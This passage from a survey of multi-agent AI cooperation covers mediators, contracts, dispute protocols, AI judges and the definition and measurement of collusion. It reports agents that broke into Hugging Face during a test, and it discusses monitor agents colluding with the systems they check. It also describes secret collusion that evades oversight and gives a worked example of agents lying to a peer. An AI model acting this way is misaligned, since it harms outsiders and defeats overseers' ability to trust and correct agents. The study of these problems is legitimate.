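In one of the broadest comparisons so far, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language model versions, all from 2025 or earlier, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma; a game where players pay into a common pot; one where a player invests and another decides whether to share the returns; and one where two players gain by undercutting each other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points. Without any mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

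To choose a mediator or contract, each agent proposed a design and then voted for every design it approved of. The game used the design with the most votes, though agents could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract. In the reputation setting, agents met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past behaviour. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

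The table gives the average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common and the others disappeared.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
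| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Many models could design a sound mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents usually voted for it. But GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

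Contracts produced the most cooperation at first but did not divide the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the simulation, this mostly stopped being a problem once the models that exploited it became rare.

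### A marketplace of selfish agents

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested mediators in a richer setting. They put 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents in a simulated market for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for every unit of the other two that it consumed, so the agents had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told each agent that it had no loyalty to the others and should care only about its own total.

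The market began with only honest traders, meaning agents with no orders to cheat. Ng and Shen then added programmed saboteurs that always defected: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150, which brought them to nearly half the market. They compared eight versions of the market, running each once. The table gives the honest agents' average total gain over the 200 rounds.

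| Version | How it worked | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carried out trades for agents that delegated | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents could cut links with some traders and request links with others | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warned, fined and suspended agents for misconduct | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Private messages and public announcements | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents could sign deals with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
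| Reputation | Everyone saw a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims could pay a fee to have an adjudicator check the record | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents could spend 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

At the start, the agents proposed and voted on designs for the mediator. Each design specified what the mediator would do if both parties to a trade delegated, and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as offered, split the difference or cancel. Cancelling for a lone delegator serves the same purpose as defecting for it in the worked example, but is milder because both sides keep their goods.

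The agents' instructions included a sample mediator design that carried out a trade if both agents delegated and cancelled it if only one did. During the trading, the instructions also described delegation as "your strongest tool against defection". The experiment therefore shows that selfish agents will use a sensible mediator, but it is weak evidence that they could have invented one without this help.

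The agents sent 57.8 per cent of their trades through the mediator, where neither side could cheat. They settled the other 42.2 per cent directly, with a defection rate of 0.0 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available discouraged cheating even in direct trades. But the agents could also see how each partner had behaved before, so they may have traded directly only with partners they already trusted.

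Agents gained more in total with the mediator than with communication alone, although they made fewer trades (8,330 compared with 12,563). The market with the mediator was also the only one in which honest agents' gains rose each time more saboteurs arrived. Still, gains in the market with only communication fell only modestly, from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. Agents in every version remembered their partners and met them repeatedly, which gave them a reason to behave well even without a mediator.

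Contracts did far worse here than in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Agents made only 2,717 trades with them and broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Ng and Shen blame the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing a contract for each trade, and say many agents saw the penalty as a risk. Agents in Tewolde and colleagues' games also had to accept the contract that won the vote, but they usually did. The penalty may also have been too low for large trades. Three units of a good are worth 9 to an agent that needs them, but the penalty was 6 for any trade.

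Reputation scores also helped little in both studies, but agents did better when they could act on what they knew by changing partners. Ng and Shen cite an earlier test in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut ties with defectors. A bad reputation may do a defector little harm if other agents have to keep dealing with it.

Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed saboteurs with ones driven by a language model, and tried six versions of their instructions to find the most damaging one. The most harmful version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but the market never collapsed. The first version raised the gains by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs gave the honest agents more chances to trade, but they ran each version only once, so chance may also explain a swing this large. The gap between the mediator and changing partners was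 only 15 per cent, so the order of the top few mechanisms is uncertain, though the poor results for sanctions and complaints are less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether agents can rely on the mediator

The worked example assumes that the mediator always follows its rule. A mediator might instead be loyal to the seller but sometimes betray the buyer, leaving the buyer with 0. If the buyer is sure that the seller will delegate, it still gains by delegating as long as the risk of betrayal is below 75 per cent, because it would get only 1 by not delegating. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance that the seller will delegate, and expects the seller to defect otherwise, the limit drops to about 23 per cent. An imperfect mediator can therefore still be useful, but delegating is no longer always the safe choice, so agents need some way to judge the mediator's record.

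A mediator must also be able to carry out its rule. This was easy in the simulated market, because the market's software moved the goods and all units of a good were the same. For the forty-dollar database, a mediator could hold the money and the file, exchange them once it had both, and return either one if the other never arrived. This would stop either side from taking the other's part without handing over its own, but it would not show whether the file was complete. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, a mediator could have chosen a language, but agents that preferred another language could have ignored the choice unless the mediator alone controlled the program.

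Agents also have a reason to try to control a powerful mediator. They could bribe or hack its operator, or influence the vote on its rules. Publishing the rules makes it easier to notice when a mediator breaks them, but doesn't help if the rules were unfair from the start. Ng and Shen's agents voted in the first round, before any saboteur had arrived, so the experiment did not test whether saboteurs could have won the vote. A marketplace could set the rules itself instead of letting the traders choose them, but it might then favour whichever side brought it more business.

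### Cartels and threats

The devices that hold agents to good agreements work equally well for bad ones. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high price or undercut the other, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means keeping the price high, which hurts the customers who pay it, but the payoff table doesn't include them. A mediator can charge the high price if both sellers delegate to it, and undercut on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. This makes the cartel stable for the same reason that mediation made the database sale honest.

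Human sellers can already achieve this effect by promising to match any competitor's price, a practice studied in research that *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites. The promise keeps rivals from winning business by charging less, though it looks good for customers. If all sellers make it, each does best by charging the monopoly price.

Program equilibrium can also enforce a very unfair deal between the parties themselves. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the database game, each agent can secure 1. If the seller always delivers sound work and the buyer pays only 30 per cent of the time, the buyer averages 5.4 and the seller 1.2. If both programs specify these actions and defect against any program that differs, the seller cannot gain by changing its program,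 since it would then get at most 1.

Binding promises also make threats believable. Suppose an agent threatens to delete a file worth 10 to a rival unless the rival pays it 8. If the agent would lose 2 by deleting the file, it may be bluffing, because it gains nothing by going ahead once the rival has refused. But if it can bind itself in advance to delete the file unless it is paid, the rival loses less by paying.

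Mediators and binding contracts can harm people who never agreed to them, such as the customers of a cartel or the victim of a threat. Making participation voluntary protects only the agents that are invited to take part. Whoever runs the mediator or enforces the contracts can protect outsiders by refusing to enforce harmful agreements, as courts commonly do with price-fixing contracts. Published rules make this easier, because a regulator can read them before anyone uses them. But someone has to work out which outsiders an agreement would harm, and agents refused by one operator may find another.

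Designers can also limit what agents know about one another. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight kinds of small programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. In their model, cooperation stands for collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other's conduct. Every simulated population ended in complete cooperation when the programs could read each other fully, and cooperation generally fell when they knew less. This suggests caution about how much an AI system can learn about another system it is meant to monitor, although results for such simple programs may not carry over to language models. Designers of marketplaces and monitoring systems may therefore want opposite things, even if they use the same agents.

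## Arbitration procedures for disputes between AI agents

After a deal goes wrong, an arbiter has to find out what happened and decide what the parties owe each other. The mediators in Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory have an easier task, since they don't have to establish whether a file was complete or what an order meant.

In law and in much of game theory, a mediator recommends a settlement but cannot impose it, while an arbitrator can enforce a decision. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compared the two in a model of conflict between states, which usually answer to no arbitrator. They found that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator if it can collect confidential information. In the contest over computing time, an agent that admitted to its rival that it would probably lose a fight would invite a worse offer. It could tell a discreet mediator the same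 thing at less risk, and the mediator could then recommend a split that both sides preferred to fighting. Hörner and colleagues found that parties who only talk to each other cannot do as well, because nothing they say stays confidential.

This is encouraging for agents on the open internet, where no authority can enforce a ruling. But the model is about avoiding a fight, whereas in a dispute over a purchase, the disputed events have already happened and one side may already have the money or the goods. A recommendation gives that side little reason to return them. Proposals for agents' purchases therefore tend to combine a binding decision with escrow, which holds the money until the decision is made.

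### Two draft protocols

Two proposals for handling disputes between agents are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires within six months unless its author renews it. Both proposals are individual submissions and do not have the status of standards.

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) defines the messages agents would exchange in a dispute and their order. The claimant files, the respondent answers, both submit evidence, and a panel deliberates and issues an award. A respondent that never answers may lose by default. The panel may include AI systems, people or both, and the parties choose beforehand between binding arbitration, mediation and an expert's finding. In Kotecha's example, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent dispute $5,000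 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond.

Each piece of evidence carries a timestamp, a signature and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry in the case record also contains the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an earlier entry without being detected. These checks show that a log hasn't changed since a party submitted it, but not that it was accurate.

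*ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol; Stone, 2026) gives more detail on what the arbitrators decide and who pays them. It starts from the observation that a perfect record of an agent's actions does not show whether they fulfilled the order. Stone reports that about 40 per cent of cases at Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, depend on ambiguous terms, but the draft cites no study for the figure.

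There is little evidence that anyone uses either protocol. Kotecha describes Consulate as the first production deployment, but Consulate is Kotecha's own company. Kotecha's draft includes a sample listing for a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but this is an example of the format, not a record of real cases. Stone requires a 90-day trial before general release to answer basic questions, including whether buyers will write adequate orders. Kotecha's draft lapsed in April 2026, while Stone's runs until March 2027.

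### A disputed hotel booking, step by step

Stone considers a small business that sends an agent to book a hotel room for 250 dollars. The business wants a room in Portland, Oregon, but the order specifies only "Portland", and the agent books one in Portland, Maine.

The procedure begins before the booking, when the business signs an arbitration mandate that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees, so neither side can look for a friendly arbitrator after the dispute has begun. The order is supposed to contain acceptance criteria, meaning checks that a program can run on whatever the seller delivers, but this order has none.

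After the booking, the agent notices the mismatch and sends its principal a flag, a non-binding warning. The business has 72 hours to respond. If it did nothing, its silence would count as approval under the standard terms and the payment would be released. It files a dispute instead and pays a fee of 10 per cent, or 25 dollars.

A program then classifies the dispute. Some questions have answers in the signed records, such as whether someone altered the log or whether the agent acted after its authority expired, and a program decides those without an arbitrator. Questions about quality or meaning go to a panel of AI systems for disputes of up to $1,000 and to a panel of people for larger ones. Stone expects some parties to disguise one kind of claim as the other, so the program has to compare the claim with the evidence.

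The hotel booking dispute goes to an AI panel chosen by a random draw that both sides can verify. The business submits the order and its agent's log. The hotel's side points out that the order contained no criteria. Within four hours, the panel finds that the order was ambiguous and that the agent's choice was reasonable. It awards 175 dollars to the business and 75 to the hotel's side, and the escrow holder pays both. The business forfeits half its fee because it did not win a full refund, which leaves it with 162.50 dollars.

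Either side may appeal within 12 hours. For the business, an appeal would cost 37.50 dollars and go to five new arbitrators, at least four of whom must take part in the decision. Their ruling would be final. Suppose the usual refund rules apply to the appeal fee, and the business expects the appeal either to win it the remaining 75 dollars or to change nothing. If it wins, it gains 75 dollars and recovers the fee. If it loses on a reasonable argument, it forfeits half the fee, so an appeal makes sense if the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If the panel would treat a losing appeal as frivolous, the business would forfeit the whole fee by losing and needs a chance above 33 per cent.

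The ruling itself is hard to defend. The buyer's agent made the mistake, and the hotel provided the room that the agent had booked. Stone attributes the buyer's 30 per cent share of the loss to the vague order, but gives no reason why the hotel's side should bear the rest. A procedure can ensure that a decision is timely and free from tampering, but the parties still depend on the arbitrators' judgement.

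The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when the arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of defaults gives the buyer a refund, but its text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel. The second rule is safer because, under the first, a dishonest buyer could win by flooding the arbitrators with traffic until they ran out of time.

The procedure would be cheap enough for the forty-dollar database. The filing fee would be 4 dollars, and the losing side would pay the arbitrators 80 cents. If the order had stated how many records the file should contain, a program could have counted them. Typical orders may not be that precise. Stone developed the draft from a brainstorming session by a panel of agents. One panel member put the chance that a typical order would contain sufficient criteria at 25 per cent, and another put it at 35 to 45 per cent. These guesses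 suggest that many cases would need a judge.

### Who may bring a case

Kotecha lets an agent file a dispute itself, naming the organisation behind it. Stone lets only principals file and limits agents to sending flags, because American law on electronic transactions and on agency treats a software agent as something that carries out a transaction, not as a party to it. The parties to a dispute are therefore always the people or organisations that the agents serve.

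This rule also puts the fee and the risk of losing on someone who can pay. *The Agent Economy* points out that nobody can compel an agent to testify, and that the only real penalty for an agent that breaks a contract is termination. A principal has money and a reputation to protect, so it has a reason not to file baseless claims.

Requiring a principal to review each dispute slows the process. If an agent makes a thousand small purchases a day and one in a hundred goes wrong, its principal has to review ten disputes a day or let the flags expire. Stone lets a principal appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file on its behalf, but human delegates can handle only so many disputes. Letting an agent file small claims within a fixed budget would remove this bottleneck, but it would also make it easier to overwhelm a rival with claims. Stone tries to prevent this by limiting each principal's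 disputes to 0.5 per cent of its transactions over the previous 30 days. Under that limit, the buyer in this example could file only half of its claims, even if all were valid.

When arbitration fails, the principals can in theory go to court. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from JAMS, a large American arbitration and mediation provider, argues that courts are badly suited to dealing with harm that one organisation's AI system does to another's. It discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026.

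The article argues that litigation rests on three assumptions that hold less well in such cases. A court needs a reasonably clear chain of causes, but here the chain runs through model settings and security flaws that only a few engineers understand. It expects the best-informed party to have a reason to give a full account, but each company has a reason to describe its own decisions favourably. It also usually remedies harm by awarding money, which does not prevent the next incident.

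JAMS recommends mediation as a supplement. Neutral experts could help the companies agree on what happened, and the companies could then promise to change their testing and to notify each other when an agent crosses a boundary. JAMS provides mediators, so it has an interest in recommending mediation, but it also concedes that a private settlement cannot replace a forensic investigation, a regulator's findings or the rights of outsiders. Its argument is strongest for rare and serious incidents between companies that had no contract. For a forty-dollar purchase, money is an adequate remedy, and meetings with experts would cost far more than the purchase itself.

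### Writing the judge into the contract

If terms are vague and courts are slow, the parties could agree on more of the procedure when they make the deal. *RFC*, a request for comments that a developer posted on an Ethereum forum, proposes fixing the whole judging process in a smart contract. The contract would name the language models that act as judges and include their exact prompts, along with a rubric of separate requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met. It would also state what evidence is admissible, how many times to run each judge, who wins an unclear case and how to divide the money. The post compares this to a procedure in Roman law, in which a magistrate wrote out the question and a private judge answered it.

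Because the procedure is cheap and known in advance, each side can run the judges before filing a dispute. A seller could find a defect and fix it before delivery. A buyer whose claim fails in a trial run has little reason to pay for a formal ruling. The system will not arbitrate a contract that leaves out an essential part of the procedure, and both sides know this when they sign.

Other developers on the forum soon showed how hard it is to write rules that cover every case. The first version required judges to report their confidence and set a minimum of 0.7 for the verdict to count. One reviewer built a case with three judges, each run five times on the same requirement. The second judge passed the work and the third failed it, so the first had the deciding vote. Its five runs produced three passes and two fails, with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69.

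The contract did not specify how to combine these scores. Their mean is 0.81, above the minimum, so the pass counts and the seller gets 100 points out of 100 and receives the money. Their median is 0.69, below the minimum, so if the median is used, the requirement fails, the seller gets 75 points when it needed 80, and the buyer receives a refund. Two programs could therefore both follow the contract faithfully and, given the same verdicts, send the money to different parties.

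The developer responded in September 2026 by removing confidence scores from the decision and requiring the judges to be unanimous. If they disagree, the case counts as unresolved, and a rule in the contract decides who gets the money. This closes the gap but makes that rule very important, because a seller that accepts refunds as the default can lose when a single judge dissents.

A party that controls the runs could also submit only the results that favour it. Suppose a seller's work is poor and a judge passes it in only 30 per cent of runs. If the judge is run five times and every result counts, the seller has a 16 per cent chance of getting the three passes it needs for a majority. If the seller could run the judge twenty times and choose which five results to submit, its chance would be 96 per cent. The participants discussed numbering the permitted runs in advance and having the company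 that hosts the model sign a receipt for each. This works only if the company refuses to run the same number twice, and the participants were still refining the idea.

A seller who can read the rubric also knows exactly what will earn a pass. If the database rubric counts records but does not check for duplicates, a seller can fill the gaps with copies. The seller would be at fault but would still pass. The forum participants agreed that a contract that meets the specification is complete. Such a contract can still be unfair, because two parties can agree on a bad rubric.

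The proposal remains a sketch. The published material includes a specification, examples and a program that checks contracts for gaps and replays recorded verdicts. The program never calls a language model, so it tests the rules for handling verdicts but not the verdicts themselves.

### Courts, appeals and precedents

Traders want to know how arbitrators will decide similar disputes, so Stone would store every ruling with the type of order it concerned. Later arbitrators would have to look up rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case is different. After the hotel ruling, a business that wrote "Portland" without a state would know it might lose part of its money. Bad rulings would also influence later cases, so an appeal matters to more people than the two who pay for it.

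*Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on the Solana blockchain, allows several appeals, each to a jury of twice the previous size plus one. The party that appeals pays the new jury and puts down a bond of the same amount, which it gets back when the dispute ends. The table gives these amounts as multiples of one juror's fee, starting from a jury of three.

| Stage | Jurors | Amount the party must put up |
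|---|---|---|
| Filing | 3 | 4 |
| First appeal | 7 | 15 |
| Second appeal | 15 | 31 |
| Third appeal | 31 | 63 |

If each juror earned one dollar, a third appeal over the database would tie up 63 dollars in a dispute over 40 dollars. The bounty for overturning a ruling grows to only 4 fees by the third appeal. The rising cost discourages parties from appealing repeatedly until they happen to win. It also favours the richer party, so a rich trader could defend a bad ruling that a poor one cannot afford to challenge.

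More ambitious designs give whole populations of agents a legal system. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that in many current systems the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Ruan would separate these powers, as a constitution does. One branch would write the rules for a task, another would carry it out, and a third would check the result before release and refer disputes to a judicial body. *AgentCity* (2026) also separates powers, but puts people in charge of the final stage. Human adjudicators sign each binding ruling with a private key, and a public record lets outsiders check what they did. The adjudicators may also step in earlier, while agents are registering, making rules or working.

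*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list sixteen institutions that a society of agents should develop. One is a judicial institution, which hears disputes and appeals and keeps a register of precedents. Ruan then examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, and the services around it, asking whether each institution had infrastructure, was operating, worked with other institutions and rested on stated principles. Enforcement met two of these four tests, since the system scans add-ons for malware and can hide suspicious ones, but the judicial institution met none. An add-on's publisher could therefore face a penalty without any formal way to contest it.

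That finding covers public evidence from March 2026. It shows what was missing, but not that Ruan's remedy would work. Both of Ruan's papers are preprints, and they recommend the kind of infrastructure promoted by the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* illustrates its legal system with an invented case of payments between countries. *AgentCity* and *Accord* are also designs, and a design cannot show how judges will behave when real parties try to influence them.

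### How reliable AI judges are

Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best where a program can check their output, as in software, and have the most difficulty where it cannot. Their example is law, where a qualified lawyer must assess the result. Arbitration mostly deals with questions that a program cannot check, because the parties can settle the others by running a test.

The simplest requirement for a judge is that it gives the same verdict on the same evidence. A participant in the *RFC* discussion described using a language model to decide whether deliveries met a contract. The participant fixed the model's version and turned off deliberate randomness, yet about 4 per cent of verdicts changed when the model reviewed the same evidence again. This is one person's unverified account. The participant also said the changes were concentrated in borderline cases, which makes the figure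 more worrying because parties rarely take clear cases to arbitration. If one case in ten were borderline and all the changes fell among those, 40 per cent of borderline verdicts would be unstable.

The judge's stated confidence was unhelpful, since it was 0.9 for verdicts that changed in the next run. Running the judge several times and counting the disagreements gives a more accurate measure of its certainty.

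Another participant explained why this happens even without deliberate randomness. Companies that host models process many users' requests in batches. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them, and a tiny difference can make the model choose another word. The participant cited work by Thinking Machines Lab in which a different method of calculation gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, but cut the amount of work the system could handle by 34 to 60 per cent or more. A company might accept that reduction for a small arbitration service, but most users of a hosted model cannot change the method themselves.

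A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, and using a panel does not always help. Suppose three judges are each right 95 per cent of the time, and the buyer gets a refund if the contract's rule is not met.

| Panel | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, independent errors | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must accept, independent errors | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Either rule, judges always make the same errors | 5% | 5% |

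A majority vote of three independent judges is much more accurate than a single judge. Requiring all three to accept the work protects buyers almost completely, but leaves one honest seller in seven unpaid. If the judges always err together, the panel is no better than one judge under either rule. Three copies of one model may come close to doing so. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave a new branch of a software project the same name.

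Stone therefore advises drawing arbitrators from different model providers and watching for pairs that agree suspiciously often. Mixed panels would also reduce the risk that a judge favours work or arguments written by its own model family. Kotecha recommends regular audits for bias and suggests checking whether arbitrators favour large organisations or large claims. These checks do not cover model family, although a seller whose agent runs on the same model as the judge could have an advantage that neither side notices.

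A judge must also avoid being deceived by a party that lies. The platform's agent in the escrow test failed to do this when it accepted the seller's claim about the postcode without proof. Anthropic tested a similar weakness by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, without seeing the facts for itself. Nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable, but the honest scouts' reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 0.62 with the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

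The trend is encouraging, but the scouts followed a script, whereas a real party can adapt its story to the judge. Often there is also no honest witness to contradict that story. However, a judge at least knows that the parties have a reason to mislead it, and the agent in the test had no such warning.

Too much scepticism can be harmful as well, especially on a panel. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This suggests giving every arbitrator the complete file and recording each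 one's opinion before they confer, so that discussion does not lead the panel to disregard the evidence.

### An arbiter in a swarm of 45 agents

Anthropic has used an AI arbiter in a working system, though for a narrow purpose. The company asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was real and whether it was new.

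The swarm found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8. Agents that ran Mythos Preview and worked separately found 21, but this comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because the swarm used 27 million tokens, while the separate agents used 6.5 million and had instructions to stay within the core of each project. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the core. Within it, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the methods complemented each other.

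The experiment had no version without an arbiter, so it cannot show how much the arbiter contributed. The total cannot be used to measure the arbiter's accuracy because it depends on the arbiter's own decisions. The experiment did show that an arbiter can keep up with dozens of agents submitting work for hours.

The arbiter's task was easier than that of a commercial arbiter. All the agents had the same instructions and served one principal, so none stood to lose money from a ruling. Whether a flaw exists is a technical question that running the code can often settle, and whether it is new depends on comparing it with earlier reports. If the arbiter wrongly rejected a finding, Anthropic lost some information.

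### What an arbiter can settle

An arbiter can rule most reliably when the parties have agreed on a test that anyone can repeat. If the database order had required 10,000 records with no blank fields, either side could have checked. A rubric extends this approach to questions that need some judgement, such as whether a website's instructions are clear. It works as long as the judge answers consistently and the rubric covers what the buyer wanted.

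Vague terms give the arbiter less evidence of what the parties intended. It can consider what the words usually mean or how the parties dealt with each other before, but it cannot recover an intention that nobody expressed. The arbiter can still end the case by applying a default rule that determines who gets the money. Reviewers of *RFC* insisted that the record should then list the case as unresolved. If the record listed the buyer as right, other agents might treat the ruling as proof that the seller had cheated, and refuse to deal with the seller.

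Some conflicts, such as the one in Anthropic's codebase experiment, involve no broken agreement. An arbiter could have chosen the language in that experiment only if all three users had authorized it to, and it would then have been making a decision for them instead of interpreting one they had already made.

Finally, an arbiter can hand over only what it controls. If the buyer relied on the incomplete database and lost $5,000, a $40 escrow covers very little of the loss. The arbiter can order the seller to pay the rest, but if the seller refuses, only a court can force it to pay. Stone warns that courts may not uphold the arbitration agreement and advises users to get a legal opinion in each country where they operate. Even a sound agreement binds only those who signed it, and Hugging Face, for example, had no agreement with the agents that attacked it.

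## What separates collusion from cooperation

Agents have to exchange information and agree on a plan whether they are sharing out work fairly or cheating someone together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) prints two messages from a simulated classroom in which a group of agents divides up tasks, each sent from one agent to another on a channel the rest of the group cannot read. In the first, the agent says it will copy posters because the job is urgent and suits its skills, and suggests that its partner pick something else so that they cover more ground. In the second, the agent proposes nudging the rest of the group towards the posters so that the two of them can avoid the heavy work. Both agents share information and propose a joint plan, but only the second plan comes at the others' expense.

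An act can also be cooperation with one group and betrayal of another. *What counts as defection?*, an essay on game theory, gives the example of a spy whose leak of classified information helps Russia and betrays America. A definition of collusion therefore has to specify whose losses and whose wishes count.

### The definitions in use

Hammond and colleagues define collusion by its harm to outsiders and its breach of the principals' wishes or the rules. Their definition doesn't require secrecy, so a cartel that announces its prices is still colluding.

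In everyday speech, "collusion" also implies secrecy. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) describes the shift from cooperation to collusion as one from "We could work together" to "We could secretly work together against them". *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies secret collusion, in which agents steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight without it showing in their message transcripts. Secrecy is a useful warning sign, but agents can have good reasons for it. For example, two agents working for the same buyer should not tell the seller the most the buyer would pay.

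Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), offer a formal definition for games in which each agent sees only part of what is going on. As Zeng and Rudzicz restate it, one starts from a baseline π, which is some way that all the agents might play. Another way of playing, π′, is weakly collusive relative to the baseline if three conditions hold:

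- There are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent is both.
- Every colluder *j* expects a higher total reward than in the baseline: *U*ʲ(π′) > *U*ʲ(π).
- Every victim *i* expects a lower one: *U*ⁱ(π′) < *U*ⁱ(π).

Strong collusion also requires both ways of playing to be Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz use weak collusion because language models don't necessarily play equilibria.

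This definition depends only on who gains and who loses, so nobody has to guess what the agents intended. But it can count ordinary competition as collusion. If two sellers' agents each find a cheaper supplier and take customers from a third, both gain and the third loses, even if the two have never heard of each other. The definition also leaves out victims who are not players, such as Hugging Face in the July attack. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) includes them by counting any third party. Under its definition, agents collude if they keep earning more than they would at the Nash equilibrium while a third party does worse than it would there.

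Other researchers define collusion as a departure from what the designer intended. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines it as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. This definition doesn't require anyone to gain or lose. Nakamura and colleagues define collusion as coordination in which a coalition (a subset of the agents) steers a system away from its intended goal while still taking part in the joint task.

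| Definition | Harm | Gain for members | Secrecy | Against the designer's or principals' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Required | Not required | Not required | Required, unless the rules forbid the act |
| Rose and colleagues, secret collusion | Usual | Not required | Required | Usual |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | Required, to another player | Required | Not required | Not required |
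| Nakamura and colleagues | Required, to the joint goal | Not required | Not required | Required |
| *Mitigating collusive self-preference* | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

### Measuring collusion with regret

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum, a test system that measures collusion by its results as well as by what agents write. It presents each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and each choice has a fixed list of options. A scoring rule adds up points for how well the chosen options work together, and all the agents are supposed to maximise the total. Because the researchers know the rule, they can calculate what the total would have been if an agent had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation.

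Regret is the best possible joint score minus the score the agents achieved. A coalition is collusive to degree Δ if its choices cause a regret of at least Δ. In practice, the researchers usually compare the score with what the same agents achieve under normal conditions, because even honest agents rarely find the best plan.

Suppose three agents each claim one of four tasks, and agents that claim the same task earn nothing for it. The table shows how many points each agent would earn for the group.

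| | Review | Test | Documentation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent C | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The best plan gives testing to A, documentation to B and the review to C, for 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 points. But A and B would each earn more if A took the review and B the testing. They agree on this privately and tell C, falsely, that the cleanup has been cancelled. C writes the documentation, and the total is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so the regret is 4.

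Regret measures how much the group lost, but not who benefited. To find that out, Nakamura and colleagues first calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 3 from the cleanup but got 1, so its regret is 2. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members, here 2 − 0 = 2.

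| Outcome | A | B | C | Joint score | Regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B collude, and C believes the lie | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B collude, but C takes the cleanup | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

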